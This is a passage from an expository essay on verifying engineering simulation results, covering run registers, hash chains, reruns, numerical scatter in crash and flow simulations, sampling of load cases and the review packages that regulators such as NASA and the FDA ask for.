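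To find discarded runs, the reviewer has to trace forward from an input to every run that used it. Suppose an analyst ran one mesh with 20 seeds and reported only the seed that passed. Listing every run that used the mesh would turn up all 20, if they are all in the database.

Provenance records may not include every run, because users can delete calculations. AiiDA's documentation page *Consistency* lists useless calculations among the reasons for deletion, along with errors and misspelt inputs. When a user deletes a calculation, AiiDA keeps the inputs and by default removes the outputs and everything computed from them, so that no result is left with an incomplete history. But if an analyst deletes 19 of 20 runs, the remaining graph correctly links one mesh, one run and one result, and looks the same as the graph of an analyst who made only one run.

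Deleting only the failed runs is harder if one workflow launched all 20. AiiDA then treats them as a unit, so deleting one failed run would by default delete the passing run too. An analyst who wanted to keep only the passing run would first have to remove the workflow separately, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Companies also have good reasons to delete simulation data. NAFEMS notes that users delete most output from the exploratory phase soon after creating it, and that nobody knows in advance which results they will need. It suggests keeping the link between the input file and a short report when deleting a large result file. A reviewer would need only a line with the run number, the input file's hash, the outcome and the peak stress, which takes up almost no space.

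The simplest way to get around a recording system is to run simulations outside it. An analyst can try 20 seeds on a laptop, find that only number 13 passes, and then run number 13 on the company's recorded server. The record of that run is accurate, signed and complete, but it doesn't show the 19 seeds that failed. NAFEMS mentions that some data management systems can't handle data from outside, so a laptop run may be missing even if the analyst has nothing to hide.

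This loophole is easier to close for an AI agent than for a person. Whoever sets up the agent can give it a machine on which the solver starts only through the recorder, and the agent has no other computer to use. But the person in charge could still run the agent 20 times and submit only the best session. A register of the runs within each session wouldn't reveal this, so the sessions need a register too.

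### Unchanged files and missing runs

All of these cases depend on the difference between integrity and completeness. A file has integrity if it hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash, while a set of records is complete if no run is missing.

A "complete" package can still leave out simulation runs. In Kunze's specification, a package is complete if every file on its list is present and, in the current version, every file in the main folder is on the list. It is valid if it is complete and all the hashes match. An analyst who packs and lists only one run out of 20 therefore has a complete and valid package. The check compares the package only with its own list, so it can't show a reviewer whether the list includes every run that took place. The hashes can't show this either, because software computes them only from the files in the package.

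It is possible to protect the list itself. Each entry in a run register can include the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the description of run $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting hash. Removing run 7 changes $h_8$ and every later hash. The analyst could recompute them all in a second, but anyone who already had a copy of a later hash could detect the change. If the office sends its latest hash to the reviewer every Friday, the reviewer can tell whether an earlier run has since been removed or altered. SLSA similarly recommends publishing hashes for software in a log that an outside organisation keeps.

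This still protects integrity, but of the register instead of a result file. It prevents someone from removing a registered run, but a run that was never registered leaves no gap. To find such runs, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the record.

### Registers and independent logs

A run register works best if the system adds each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result, and gives it a unique sequential number. If the report cites run 20, the reviewer can then ask for runs 1 to 19. A list that the analyst writes at the end of the project is much weaker, because even well-meaning people forget runs that produced nothing useful.

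Logs kept for other purposes can reveal runs that are missing from the register. On a shared computer, the job scheduler, which decides when each job starts, normally logs the user, the start and end times, and whether the job finished. Commercial solvers usually need a licence from a server, which can log who borrowed one and for how long. The IT department maintains these logs and rarely has a stake in whether a design passes.

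Suppose the register lists 412 runs and the scheduler's log shows 431 solver jobs in the same months. The 19 extra jobs may belong to another project, or they may be runs with other seeds that the analyst deliberately left out. The log doesn't show which, but the reviewer can ask about those specific jobs. Job counts can also hide runs, because one job can run many models in a row. In that case, the job's duration is more informative than the count. If a run takes 40 minutes and the register lists one run for a job that lasted 13 hours and 20 minutes, the job had time for 20 runs.

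The logs are also incomplete. A licence log doesn't normally show which model the user ran, and a run with a free solver on a private laptop appears in neither log. A match between the register and the logs therefore shows only that no run on the company's computers is missing from the register. At Hamaoka, the contractors' reports had to serve as the outside evidence because Chubu Electric had kept almost no records of its own.

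### Fixing the choices before the runs

An analysis plan makes extra runs less useful to the analyst, although it doesn't help the reviewer find them. Before the first run, the analyst writes down the meshes, seeds, load cases and acceptance limits, and gives the plan to the reviewer. If the plan is confidential, the analyst can hand over only its hash at first, since any later change to the plan would change the hash.

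For the plate, the plan might specify meshes of 8, 4 and 2 mm, all four load cases, a limit of 250 MPa and unaveraged stresses at the top and bottom faces. It might also require the analyst to refine the mesh again unless the 2 mm result differs from the 4 mm result by less than 5 per cent. For a part with random scatter, the plan would list the 20 seeds and require the report to include all 20 results, even if the analyst then makes 500 private runs.

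Leo and colleagues distinguish between a record of the planned steps and a record of what happened, and a reviewer can compare the two. A PROV record can also include a statement that someone followed a plan, but that statement is only as reliable as the person or program that made it. Without a record of the runs, the regulator couldn't see that Chubu Electric's staff weren't following the rule they had announced.

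An analyst can also make private runs before writing the plan. After trying 100 sets of seeds, they could write a plan that names the one set that passes, and the dates would all be in order. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing the seeds for the run that counts after the analyst hands over the finished input file. The inadequate part from the earlier example then has only its single-run chance of passing, 9 per cent, no matter how many runs the analyst made in private.

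This works for seeds but not for support stiffness, which the analyst has to judge and may have tried several values for first. The plan at least lets the reviewer see that judgement before there is a passing result to defend.

Engineers would soon ignore a plan that allowed no changes. Designers often try many shapes before settling on one, and planning each attempt has little value. The plan matters for the final check of the chosen design. Even during that check, a run may fail to converge and need smaller load steps. The analyst can then add a dated amendment that gives the reason and leave the original text in place, so the reviewer can see whether the change came before or after an unfavourable result.

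### Faultless records of wrong analyses

These records don't show that the model is right. Suppose the analyst corrects the thickness of the plate to 10 mm, runs the model again and records everything, but enters a pressure of 3 kN/m² instead of the specified 5 kN/m². If the pressure is the only load and the analysis is linear, the peak stress falls from 295 to 177 MPa, and the plate appears to pass comfortably. The hashes match from the figure back to the input file, the register has no gaps and the run follows the plan. Only someone who compares the load with the specification will find the error. The Modelica Association warns in its standard that good documentation doesn't guarantee the quality of the work it describes.

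Sleipner A would probably have passed such an inspection too, since a perfect record would only have let the reviewer trace the printed shear forces back to the mesh. The record might have helped investigators work out afterwards how much of the error came from the mesh and how much from the later processing.

The plot can mislead in the same way. For the steel block with the long passage, the analyst's script might cut the model along a plane that misses the overstress at the wall. The record would contain the script, the position of the plane and a matching hash for the picture. A reviewer who already suspected the overstress could use the script to move the plane and find it, but the record alone gives no reason to suspect it.

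## Rerunning the delivered model

A reviewer can use a provenance record to trace a number to a run, but has to trust whoever made the record. A rerun requires less trust because someone other than the author runs the delivered model again and compares the output with the report. Japan already uses this method in building approval. GBRC's *Structure Judgment Center*, which carries out the kind of second review that followed the Aneha scandal, checks structural calculations either by examining the documents or by recalculating the building.

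### From the package to the figures

The reviewer first copies the package to a computer with no access to the analyst's folders. If the package is missing a file that the input file refers to, the solver will stop with an error on this computer, whereas on the analyst's machine it would find the file and run. Such gaps are common and usually innocent. According to *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), the US National Academies found that several systematic efforts to reproduce computed results had failed in more than half of their attempts, mainly because data, code or instructions were missing or incomplete.

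The reviewer should first move any finished result files in the package to a separate folder, so that the plotting program can't open an old one by mistake. The reviewer then runs the model with the solver version, command and number of processor cores that the analyst used, and keeps the log.

The first comparison uses quantities that describe the whole model, such as mass, total load, reactions and energy. In a linear analysis with fixed supports, the energy stored in the deformed structure is

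$$U = \tfrac{1}{2} f^{T} u$$

which is half the sum of each nodal force times the displacement in its direction. Energy reveals differences that reactions miss. If the report describes a 12 mm plate bending under a fixed pressure and the delivered plate is 10 mm thick, the reactions to the pressure are the same in both runs. But bending stiffness depends on the cube of the thickness, so the rerun gives $1.2^3 = 1.73$ times the energy. If the report doesn't give the energy, the largest displacement is a good substitute, since it grows by the same factor. For crashes there are more quantities to compare. Li, Chen and Zais, in *Numerical Differences Observed Due to Different Binaries of LS-DYNA*, compared versions of a crash solver on one car model by plotting its internal and contact energies as well as displacements, velocities and accelerations.

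If these quantities agree, the reviewer compares the peak stresses and their locations, and then the stresses at every node. With $s_i$ for the stress at node $i$ in the analyst's result file and $r_i$ for the stress in the rerun, a common measure of the overall difference is

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

This measure can be tiny even if the one important value is wrong. Suppose a model has 264,000 stress values of about 100 MPa and a single peak of 300 MPa, and someone has changed the peak to 240 MPa in the delivered result file. The overall difference is 0.12 per cent. The reviewer therefore also needs the largest difference at any single node, which is 60 MPa here.

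The figures come last, and each is worth making twice. The first version uses the analyst's settings and should match the figure in the report. For the second, the reviewer chooses the averaging, section, shell surface and colour scale. If the first version matches but the second shows a stress above the limit, the reported figure was genuine but left out something important.

### Rounding and the order of addition

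Rerunning the same file may not reproduce the results exactly, even if they were reported honestly. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With only four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. In a parallel run, each processor core handles part of the mesh and the solver adds up the cores' contributions, so changing the number of cores changes the order of addition.

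Rounding error hardly matters in a routine linear analysis. Even if the equations magnify it a hundred million times, about eight correct digits remain, and reports seldom print more than four. If the report gives a peak of 205 MPa, the rerun should give between 204.5 and 205.5 MPa. A result of 212 MPa needs an explanation, such as a different solver version or averaging method.

Crash simulations are more sensitive. *Processor count independent results challenges and progress* (2017), about the crash solver LS-DYNA, explains that a difference in a single bit usually spreads because the program soon takes a different branch. The results usually still differ only slightly. A difference of one part in $10^{16}$ reaches 1 per cent after about 47 doublings. A crash run has several hundred thousand time steps, so one doubling every 5,000 steps would be enough to reach 1 per cent before the run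 ends.

Rounding errors can also change which way a structure buckles. *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic* (2018) describes 100 simulations of a column, clamped at both ends and loaded from above, in which small random rounding errors alone determined the buckling direction. A reviewer who compared, node by node, two runs that buckled in different directions would find large differences, although the column might fail at the same load in both. Buckling loads and peak stresses are better quantities to compare in this case.

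Some programs can give different results when the same model is rerun unchanged. Mehdi (2023) reported on a support forum that repeated LS-DYNA runs on a single core gave different results. An employee of Ansys, the program's maker, replied that without the consistency setting, the order in which the program adds numbers changes between runs. The setting can add up to 15 per cent to the computing time. The version number may also not be enough to identify the program. Ansys notes that two parallel variants of the same version can give different results, mainly because they handle contact between parts differently.

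### Scatter in crash simulations

In *Numerical Reproducibility of Human Body Model Crash Simulations*, Östh, Pipkorn and Forsberg (2021) ran a detailed model of a car occupant on five computer systems belonging to three organisations. When every system used 64 cores, the results agreed to about four digits across the systems, apart from a few small deviations such as 713 against 714.

Changing the number of cores changed the results. In a full frontal crash, the standard deviation of the measured quantities ranged from 0.3 to 5.7 per cent of the mean. In an oblique crash, the head injury criterion (HIC), which is calculated from the head's acceleration, ranged from 455 to 1,028 over five runs. The head slid off the airbag, and in only some runs it then hit the occupant's own arm, the door trim or the steering wheel.

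*CRADIPOR* (Chaillou, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives 700 as a typical limit for this criterion. The same oblique crash could pass or fail depending on the number of cores, and with 64 cores it failed at 739. An analyst could try several core counts and report only the result of 455. A reviewer who used the same core count would probably also get 455 and conclude the report was sound. The number of cores acts much like a random seed here, but few readers would think to ask about it.

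A paper in the LS-DYNA archive DYNAlook describes users who have to fix the number of cores for a whole vehicle programme because of this noise. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety, similarly requires pedestrian impact simulations to use the same solver version, platform, precision and number of cores that were used to certify the human model. Östh and colleagues support the rule but point out that it can't remove the scatter, because the solver divides the whole model among the cores differently whenever the car model changes.

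Chaillou and colleagues, some of whom work at Renault, simulated a 65 km/h frontal crash 15 times with identical inputs. They looked for points on the car whose positions at the height of the crash differed by more than 5 mm between runs, a tenth of the roughly 50 mm by which they expected the footwell to be pushed in. Repeating every simulation often enough to measure this scatter would take 10 or 20 times as much computing, which they consider impractical in industry. Comparing full fields also takes a lot of storage, since one run saved at 289 points in time took up 167 GB.

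They therefore trained a program to recognise the scattered points from a single run. Its best versions classified more than 98 per cent of both scattered and stable points correctly. The program has not yet been shown to work on cars whose design has changed since the training runs, but a tool like this could help a reviewer decide which parts of a crash model to check with repeated runs.

Scatter can come from the design as well as from the computation. In *Reasons for Scatter in Crash Simulation Results*, Thole and Mei ran a BMW model 16 times from one input file and found that the positions of points differed by up to 14 cm between runs. They traced the difference to a rail along the car that could buckle in two ways. Rounding determined which way it buckled, and slightly redesigning the rail made the results much more stable. Small dents and variations in thickness could have the same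 effect in a real rail. The reviewer should therefore treat such scatter as information about the design. Thole and Mei recommend testing for it by varying dimensions within production tolerances rather than relying on rounding.

### Turbulent flow

In turbulent flow, tiny differences grow until two runs have their eddies in different places. *The growth of rounding errors and the repetitivity of Large Eddy Simulation* (Senoner, García and colleagues, 2008) compared a turbulent channel with smooth flow through a pipe, using large eddy simulation, which computes the larger eddies individually. Only the turbulent flow was highly sensitive to rounding errors. Its momentary pattern depended on the number of processors, the precision of the arithmetic and changes in the starting values near the limit of that precision. According to the University of Montpellier, methods that solve only for the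 average flow don't have this problem.

The differences can affect quantities that engineers use. Haringa, Rautenbach and colleagues (2025) examined simulations of stirred tanks, which engineers use to predict how well the contents mix. Rounding and the order of parallel operations make runs with the same input drift apart, though in theory they should give the same flow, and the predicted mixing time varies as a result.

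A reviewer should therefore compare averages. If a force fluctuates with standard deviation $s$, and its values remain related over a time $\tau$, then the average over a much longer time $T$ has a standard deviation of about

$$s_{mean} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{T}}$$

For a drag force that fluctuates by 10 per cent of its mean, with $\tau$ = 0.5 s and $T$ = 100 s, this is 1 per cent. Two honestly computed averages would typically differ by about 1.4 per cent. If the analyst averaged over only 10 s, the typical difference would be about 4.5 per cent, so a disagreement of 4 per cent would mean little. The estimate holds only if the flow has settled into a steady pattern of fluctuation and does not switch to another partway through the run.

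### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

To decide how much difference is acceptable, climate scientists run a trusted version of a model many times with tiny changes to the starting temperatures, then judge a new version against the spread of the results. *HECT* (2020) describes this as ensemble consistency testing, and a tool for it comes with a widely used American climate model. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), the new results need only be statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones, not identical. For example, *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) compares a rewritten land model with the original on 32 variables over five simulated years. The baseline comes from ten extra runs of the original, each with a change of about $10^{-14}$ degrees in the initial soil temperature.

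A reviewer can do much the same with a crash model by changing the number of cores or moving a few nodes by a billionth of a millimetre. Suppose $n$ such runs have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$. If the results follow a normal distribution, another run of the same model should fall within

$$m \pm t\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

If the reported result came from a single run of the delivered model, and results vary between runs in a roughly normal distribution, it should fall within $ts\sqrt{1+1/n}$ of the mean of $n$ reruns about 95 per cent of the time. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the reruns, and $t$ is a factor from a standard statistical table that allows for the small number of runs. With three runs, the tolerance is five standard deviations on either side, so only a large mismatch would stand out. It falls to 3.0 with five runs and 2.4 with ten, but only to 2.1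 with 20.

For example, ten reruns of a crash simulation push the footwell in by 52 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The tolerance is then 47.3 to 56.7 mm. A reported value of 45 mm is outside this range and needs an explanation, but 48 mm would fit and could well come from the delivered model. However, if the intrusion limit is 50 mm, about 84 per cent of runs would exceed it. The reviewer therefore has to compare the repeated runs with the limit as well as with the report.

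The formula can mislead if a rail buckles in two modes. Half the runs may give 40 mm and the other half 60 mm, so the tolerance will include 50 mm, which no run produces. Plotting the individual results would show this. Percentages are also misleading for values near zero. In a side impact, Östh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 20 per cent in a spinal force, but the mean force was only 0.19 kN, so the scatter was about 40 N. A reviewer who compares 40 unrelated quantities at the 95 per cent level should also expect about two to fall outside their tolerances by chance, so it is better to choose a few important quantities before the rerun.

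### Attempts to reproduce published simulations

Researchers can struggle to reproduce even their own work. Mesnard and Barba (2016), in *Reproducible and replicable CFD*, tried to repeat their group's earlier simulation of air flowing around the cross-section of a gliding snake. The original study's main finding was that lift increased sharply when the body met the air at 35 degrees. The pair had kept the original code and data, and also used three other flow programs, but the work still took three years and more than 100 runs.

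Two of the three other programs reproduced the finding. One gave average forces within 3 per cent of the original, and the other gave average lift within 5 per cent. The third, the group's own rewrite of its original program, used the same numerical method but didn't show the extra lift. Part of the difference arose because the body had shifted by less than the width of one grid cell. The group also spent months looking for a suitable condition at the outflow edge in one of the successful programs, because they were searching for "convective" and the program called it "advective".

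They then reran the original program with identical input. The old version of a library for solving equations no longer ran on their computers, so they used the next version, along with newer hardware and a newer compiler. The forces began to drift from the published ones after about 60 time units. The average lift still matched because they averaged between 32 and 64 time units, a range they call reasonable but arbitrary. A reviewer who compared only this average would have missed the drift. Averaging over a later period might have led a reviewer to reject an honest result.

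The same researchers later rebuilt another group's simulation of a flapping wing from the published paper, without its code or input files. *[Re] Three-dimensional wake topology and propulsive performance of low-aspect-ratio pitching-rolling plates* (Mesnard and Barba, 2021) reports that they reproduced the trends and declared the replication a success. In the basic case, however, the original average thrust coefficient was 1.46, while theirs was 0.91 on the standard grid and 0.99 on a finer one. That may be close enough for a scientific question about trends, but a design that needed a coefficient of at least 1.2 would pass under the original model and fail under the rebuilt one.

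These are difficult flow problems, and their results have little bearing on a linear analysis of a bracket. But they show why a failed rerun calls for further investigation. Before suspecting the analyst, the reviewer should try the exact software version used originally and check the settings with the person who ran the model.

### Rerunning some of the load cases

A reviewer can usually rerun every load case in a linear analysis, because load cases with the same supports share one stiffness matrix. Most of the computing time goes into processing that matrix once, and each further load case adds little. In nonlinear and crash analyses, every load case may need its own long run, so a reviewer who doesn't have time for all of them has to choose which to rerun.

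Suppose a report covers 40 load cases and someone has altered the results of two. The reviewer picks 10 at random. The chance that neither altered case is among them is the chance that both are among the 30 left out, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \approx 0.44$$

With 20 reruns the chance rises to 76 per cent, and it takes 31 reruns to reach 95 per cent. If eight cases were altered, ten reruns would find at least one of them 92 per cent of the time, but if one case was altered, they would find it only 25 per cent of the time. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread falsification but often misses a single changed number, which may be enough to get an unsafe part approved.

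These percentages assume that the alteration is larger than the tolerance, so the reviewer would recognise it, and that the analyst does not know which cases the reviewer will pick. The reviewer should draw the cases at random after receiving the report, since people tend to pick the first case, the last one and a few in between.

It makes sense to add the cases that matter most, such as the one with the smallest reported margin. But an analyst who lowers a failing stress can lower it far enough that the case no longer looks critical, so the reviewer should also pick loads that seem severe from the specification before looking at the results. If any case does not match, the estimate of 44 per cent no longer applies, and the reviewer has good reason to rerun the other 30.

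Sampling also works across projects. NILIM, a Japanese government research institute, reports that the responses to the Aneha scandal included checks of 103 buildings drawn from the work of approval agencies and of 389 blocks of flats nationwide. If 1 per cent of all blocks had detectable false calculations, a random sample of 389 would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding one would show that the problem existed elsewhere, but would not identify most of the other affected buildings.

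### Which kinds of misreporting a rerun exposes

A rerun is best at catching reported numbers that the delivered model doesn't produce. Repeating the calculation for Aneha's building in Taito under the full earthquake load would have exposed the reduced forces in the strength check, whether someone had swapped pages, edited the output or typed the wrong number. A rerun would also expose a stress plot from an older, thicker plate, as long as the change in thickness alters the results by more than the tolerance.

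Scripts need more care because one that draws curves from preset numbers will draw the same curves again, and the rerun will appear to succeed. The reviewer should read the stresses from the new result file with independent software. A quick change to an input is also a useful test. In a linear analysis, increasing the load by 10 per cent must increase each stress component by 10 per cent, but a hard-coded value will not change.

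A rerun also makes misleading plots easy to expose, because the reviewer gets the full field and can save results at shorter intervals than the original run did.

Rerunning the delivered model doesn't reveal omitted runs, because repeating the one seed that passed gives the same result. A perfect match may even mislead the reviewer, who could take it as evidence that the analyst was honest about everything else. The reviewer has to vary something to learn about the missing runs.

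A rerun won't show that a model is wrong. It uses the same wrong loads from the input file, and it reproduces calculations copied from another building. An honest analyst who misunderstood how a part is bolted down can pass a rerun with a model that is wrong throughout.

### New seeds at Hamaoka

At Hamaoka, a rerun might have shown that the chosen waves were unusually mild only if it used new seeds, since the submitted seeds would have reproduced the same waves. This is an inference from how Chubu Electric selected the waves, as no published account describes anyone testing them this way.

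In the earlier example with invented numbers, single waves averaged 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of 150 gal, so the difference between the averages of two unselected sets of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 47 gal. A set assembled around one mild wave could average about 600 gal, against about 1,000 gal for a new set. That difference is more than eight standard deviations, so a single new set of 20 waves would be enough to show that something was wrong.

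The other method, choosing one of 100 complete sets, is harder to detect. The lowest set averaged 916 gal, only 84 gal below the true mean. Two unselected sets would differ by that much in the same direction about one time in 26, so the difference proves little. Generating 2,000 new waves would lower that chance to about one in 150, but generating more would barely lower it further because the submitted set still has only 20 waves.

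The pattern across scenarios would be more convincing. The average of a set chosen without bias is about as likely to be above the true average as below it. If ten unrelated scenarios all had submitted averages below the new ones, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in a thousand. The company had presented 225 waves as representative. But some scenarios shared random numbers, so they would not all count as separate evidence. Staff were also not necessarily looking for the mildest waves.

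To run this test, a regulator would have needed the seeds, the fault model, the program, and enough detail to generate new waves in the same way. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant* reports that the company had not documented its requirements for generating the motions. The contractors might have been able to supply that information.

### Changing the mesh, the solver or the modeller

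The more a second analysis differs from the first, the more kinds of error it can reveal, but the harder it becomes to explain a disagreement:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same files and settings | Invented, edited or outdated results | Omitted runs, wrong loads | One run |
| Different core counts | A result that depends on rounding | Wrong loads or supports | One run per core count |
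| New seeds | An unusually favourable random draw | A wrong assumption about the scatter | One run per seed |
| Finer mesh | A peak that has not settled | Wrong loads or supports | One much larger run |
| Second solver | Software errors and hidden default settings | Errors in the shared input | A licence and the translation of the model |
| Independently built model | A misread drawing, wrong loads or supports | Errors in the specification | A second engineer's time |
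| Hand calculation | Forces that don't balance, results of the wrong size | Local peaks and complicated behaviour | Minutes to hours |

Halving the element size in a solid model produces about eight times as many elements. A crash simulation also needs half the time step, so it takes about 16 times as much computing. Refining only the region around the reported peak usually takes less. The reviewer should look at the change in the result as well as its value. In the flapping-wing study, going from 21 to 72 million grid cells raised the average thrust by 7.9 per cent, which would be too much for a design with a 5 per cent margin.

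A second solver is most useful when the reviewer suspects the software. Translating the input can introduce new mistakes, because two programs may use different names or defaults for the same thing, as with the outflow condition in the snake study. A correct translation also copies any wrong load in the original model, so both programs give the same wrong answer. Agreement between two solvers is therefore much stronger evidence that the software works than that the model is right.

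An independently built model is the best check on the analyst's assumptions. The second engineer should start from the drawings and the specification, without seeing the first input file, and decide for themselves how the supports work. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) calls success with newly written software a "much stronger quality indicator" than success with the original program. But it warns that if the original work can't be rerun, the cause of a disagreement can be very hard to find. The flapping-wing study had this difficulty with its thrust figures. The reviewer should therefore rerun the delivered model first, even when planning to commission another.

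Preparing and checking a new model may take more work than running it. Each flapping-wing run took between 8.1 and 13.8 hours on two powerful computers with graphics processors, but preparing and checking a model needs an engineer who understands the problem. AI agents could reduce this work by building the second model from the drawings, but two copies of the same agent are not necessarily independent. If two modellers each misread a certain kind of support in 10 per cent of drawings, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Two copies of an agent with the same error rate could both be wrong nearly 10 per cent of the time if they misread the same drawings, and their models would agree.

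Hand calculations are quick enough to do before any of these checks. They can give a rough estimate of the main forces, as with the tricell walls of Sleipner A, though not the stress beside a small fillet. If the reported forces are far below the estimate, the reviewer can send the analysis back before rerunning the model.

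## What the reviewer should be given

A reviewer needs only the report and the design specification to do hand calculations. For almost every other check, the analyst has to provide more, which takes time, costs money or reveals confidential information. A reviewer could reasonably ask for any of four things: a clear report, the report with a runnable model, the model with its full run history, or a separate analysis by an independent party.

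### A clear report

A competent engineer who reads thirty clear pages can see that a support is unrealistic, a load is missing or a beam is too slender for its span. Rerunning the files does not reveal these problems. This kind of review could have caught the wrong shear forces in Sleipner A's walls. A report also requires no software licence, discloses little confidential information and is more likely to be read than a folder with 40 GB of results. Japan ERI was so overloaded that its staff would probably not have opened extra files.

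For this kind of review, the report has to give the total load and the reactions, the highest stress in the model and its location, the averaging method, the results for every mesh in the final series, the solver version, and the number of runs with each outcome. This fits on one page.

The report's author supplies every item, which is a weakness. If the page gives an unaveraged peak of 240 MPa and 14 discarded runs, the reviewer can't tell if the true figures were 290 MPa and 140 runs. A clear report is good for catching honest mistakes and careless falsification, such as the joined pages in Taito, but a careful author can write a clear and consistent report about a model that nobody ran.

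### A runnable model

With the model, a reviewer can check the reported numbers, and this can change how analysts work even if reviewers seldom do it. Suppose a client reruns one report in ten, chosen at random. An analyst who submits one false report has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a rerun, but over 20 false reports the chance of at least one rerun is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Spot checks partly answer the objection that reviewers have no time. They are better at catching someone who habitually falsifies results than at protecting the users of any one design.

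Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a crash model can contain a car's whole structure before the car goes on sale, and a material model may contain expensive test data. The owner can invite the reviewer to work at its office, or the two can agree on an outside firm to run the model under a confidentiality agreement. Some solvers also read encrypted material data, so the reviewer can run the model without seeing the numbers. But the reviewer would then miss an error such as a yield stress of 350 MPa for a steel that the drawing specifies as 250 MPa. Simulating a single element of the material as it is stretched until it yields would reveal the error, but would also reveal part of what the owner wanted to hide.

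If only one joint is in question, the owner can cut it out of the model and supply the displacements along the cut. The reviewer can then rerun the joint without seeing the rest of the structure, but has to take those displacements on trust.

A reviewer without a licence can hire someone who has one, as Abbey suggests, or watch the analyst run the model over a video link. Watching is weak evidence if the analyst chooses what to show, so the reviewer should request an unannounced change, such as 7 per cent more load, and work out the expected result beforehand. Computing time matters mainly for crash and flow simulations, since a linear model of a bracket usually runs in minutes.

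A successful rerun can also make a reviewer too confident. Suppose 10 of 100 reports present an unsafe design as safe, two because the numbers don't match the model and eight because of wrong loads or omitted runs. Rerunning all 100 models exposes the two mismatches. Eight of the remaining 98 designs are still unsafe, so a match reduces the risk only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. If eight reports had mismatched numbers and two had wrong loads or omitted runs, the risk would fall to 2.2 per cent. The rerun is worth doing either way, but the reviewer should record only what it showed and note what wasn't checked, for example "the delivered model gives the reported 205 MPa; loads not checked".

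### The full run history

A run history is the most direct way to see what the analyst left out. At Hamaoka, the company admitted the selection only after the NRA asked for the contractors' reports.

Most of a run history is of no interest to the reviewer. In the earlier example of 412 runs, only 20 failed to converge or exceeded the limit, so the analyst can hand over one line per run, with full files only for those 20. However, if the analyst alone decides which failures were trivial, a collapse can be dismissed as a typing error. The reviewer therefore also needs access to the logs of the supposedly trivial failures, and should open a few at random.

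Engineers who know that a client will see every attempt may try fewer ideas or move their experiments to a private laptop. A lawyer could later cite an early run above the limit as proof that the company knew of a danger, even if nobody built that version. Early runs can also reveal unannounced products.

Agreeing on when disclosure starts would address much of this. The team would keep its register of simulation runs private until it freezes the design, and the reviewer would see every run after that. Since an analyst could hide unfavourable runs by making them just before the freeze, someone outside the team should hold a copy of the earlier entries and open it if a dispute arises.

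### A separate analysis

If a second engineer builds a model from the drawings and also finds the design safe, the reviewer has evidence that doesn't depend on the first analyst's honesty or skill. The number of runs the first analyst discarded may then matter little. The second engineer also doesn't need the first model, which avoids disputes over its confidentiality, although the drawings may be confidential too.

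The usual objection to a second, independent analysis is its cost, and this is a good objection for a routine part. Suppose 1 per cent of designs would fail in service despite a passing analysis, and an independent analysis would catch half of them. If a failure costs €50 million, the second analysis saves an average of €250,000 per design, which justifies paying €60,000 for it, but the average saving falls to €1,000 if a failure costs €200,000.

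It also matters who chooses the second firm. If the company seeking approval chooses, it can go to another firm whenever one objects. If each firm has a one-in-five chance of approving an unsafe design, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three firms approves it is $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$. An analyst can do the same thing by running a simulation with several random seeds and reporting only a favourable result. The client or the authority should therefore choose the firm, or at least see every report that the company commissioned.

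A separate analysis does not check the original report. Both models may give a peak of 200 MPa even if the plots in the first report came from somewhere else. This hardly matters for this design, but it does matter if the same analyst's next ten reports will be accepted without a second analysis.

### Matching the package to the risk

For most projects, the report and the input files are a sensible minimum. The analyst already has the input files, the reviewer can store them unopened, and nobody could reliably reconstruct them five years later. The run history is worth adding when the analyst could benefit from choosing among results, for example when results depend on a random seed, nonlinear runs may stop early, or the design is close to its limit. An independent analysis is easiest to justify when a failure could kill people and the decision rests mainly on simulation.

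NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (current revision NASA-STD-7009B, approved on 5 March 2024) similarly grades simulations by the consequences of the decision and the simulation's influence on it. It also comes fairly close to requiring a run history. NASA first wrote the standard in response to a 2004 report and to findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

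### What the rules require

The NASA standard requires a record of the inputs and of "observed warning messages, error messages, and explanations for the messages". Reports to decision makers must include these records, though a reference to where they are stored can be enough. Reports must also include an explicit warning about any such messages and at least a qualitative estimate of their effect.

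A run that finishes normally with a stress above the limit may produce no error message, so these rules don't clearly cover it. The standard recommends, but does not require, that teams record the versions of their results and explain all failure modes. None of its 43 requirements mentions stress averaging or calls for a reviewer to rerun the model, and NASA states that the standard doesn't require technical reviews. A project can also drop requirements with formal approval. NASA (2026) has since produced a handbook on how to comply.

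The standard requires a report to describe the uncertainty in its results or state clearly that no estimate is available. A similar rule could require analysts to list their discarded runs or state that they kept no record of them, and few analysts would want to sign the second statement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on the report and the case for trusting the model. It finalised its guidance, *Reporting of Computational Modeling Studies in Medical Device Submissions*, in September 2016. According to FDAnews' *Guidance Addresses Computational Modeling in Device Submissions*, the guidance recommends a format, organisation and content for reports, with an appendix on solid mechanics. RegDesk, a consultancy, notes that the guidance isn't binding and that companies can use another approach that meets the regulations.

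FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (November 2023), recommends a "risk-informed framework" for judging physics-based models. Lenz (2022), under the same title, reports that the agency complained in its draft that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for the model's credibility. Both the draft and the final guidance consist of recommendations, so neither can by itself oblige a company to state its averaging method, list failed runs, deliver input files or support a rerun.

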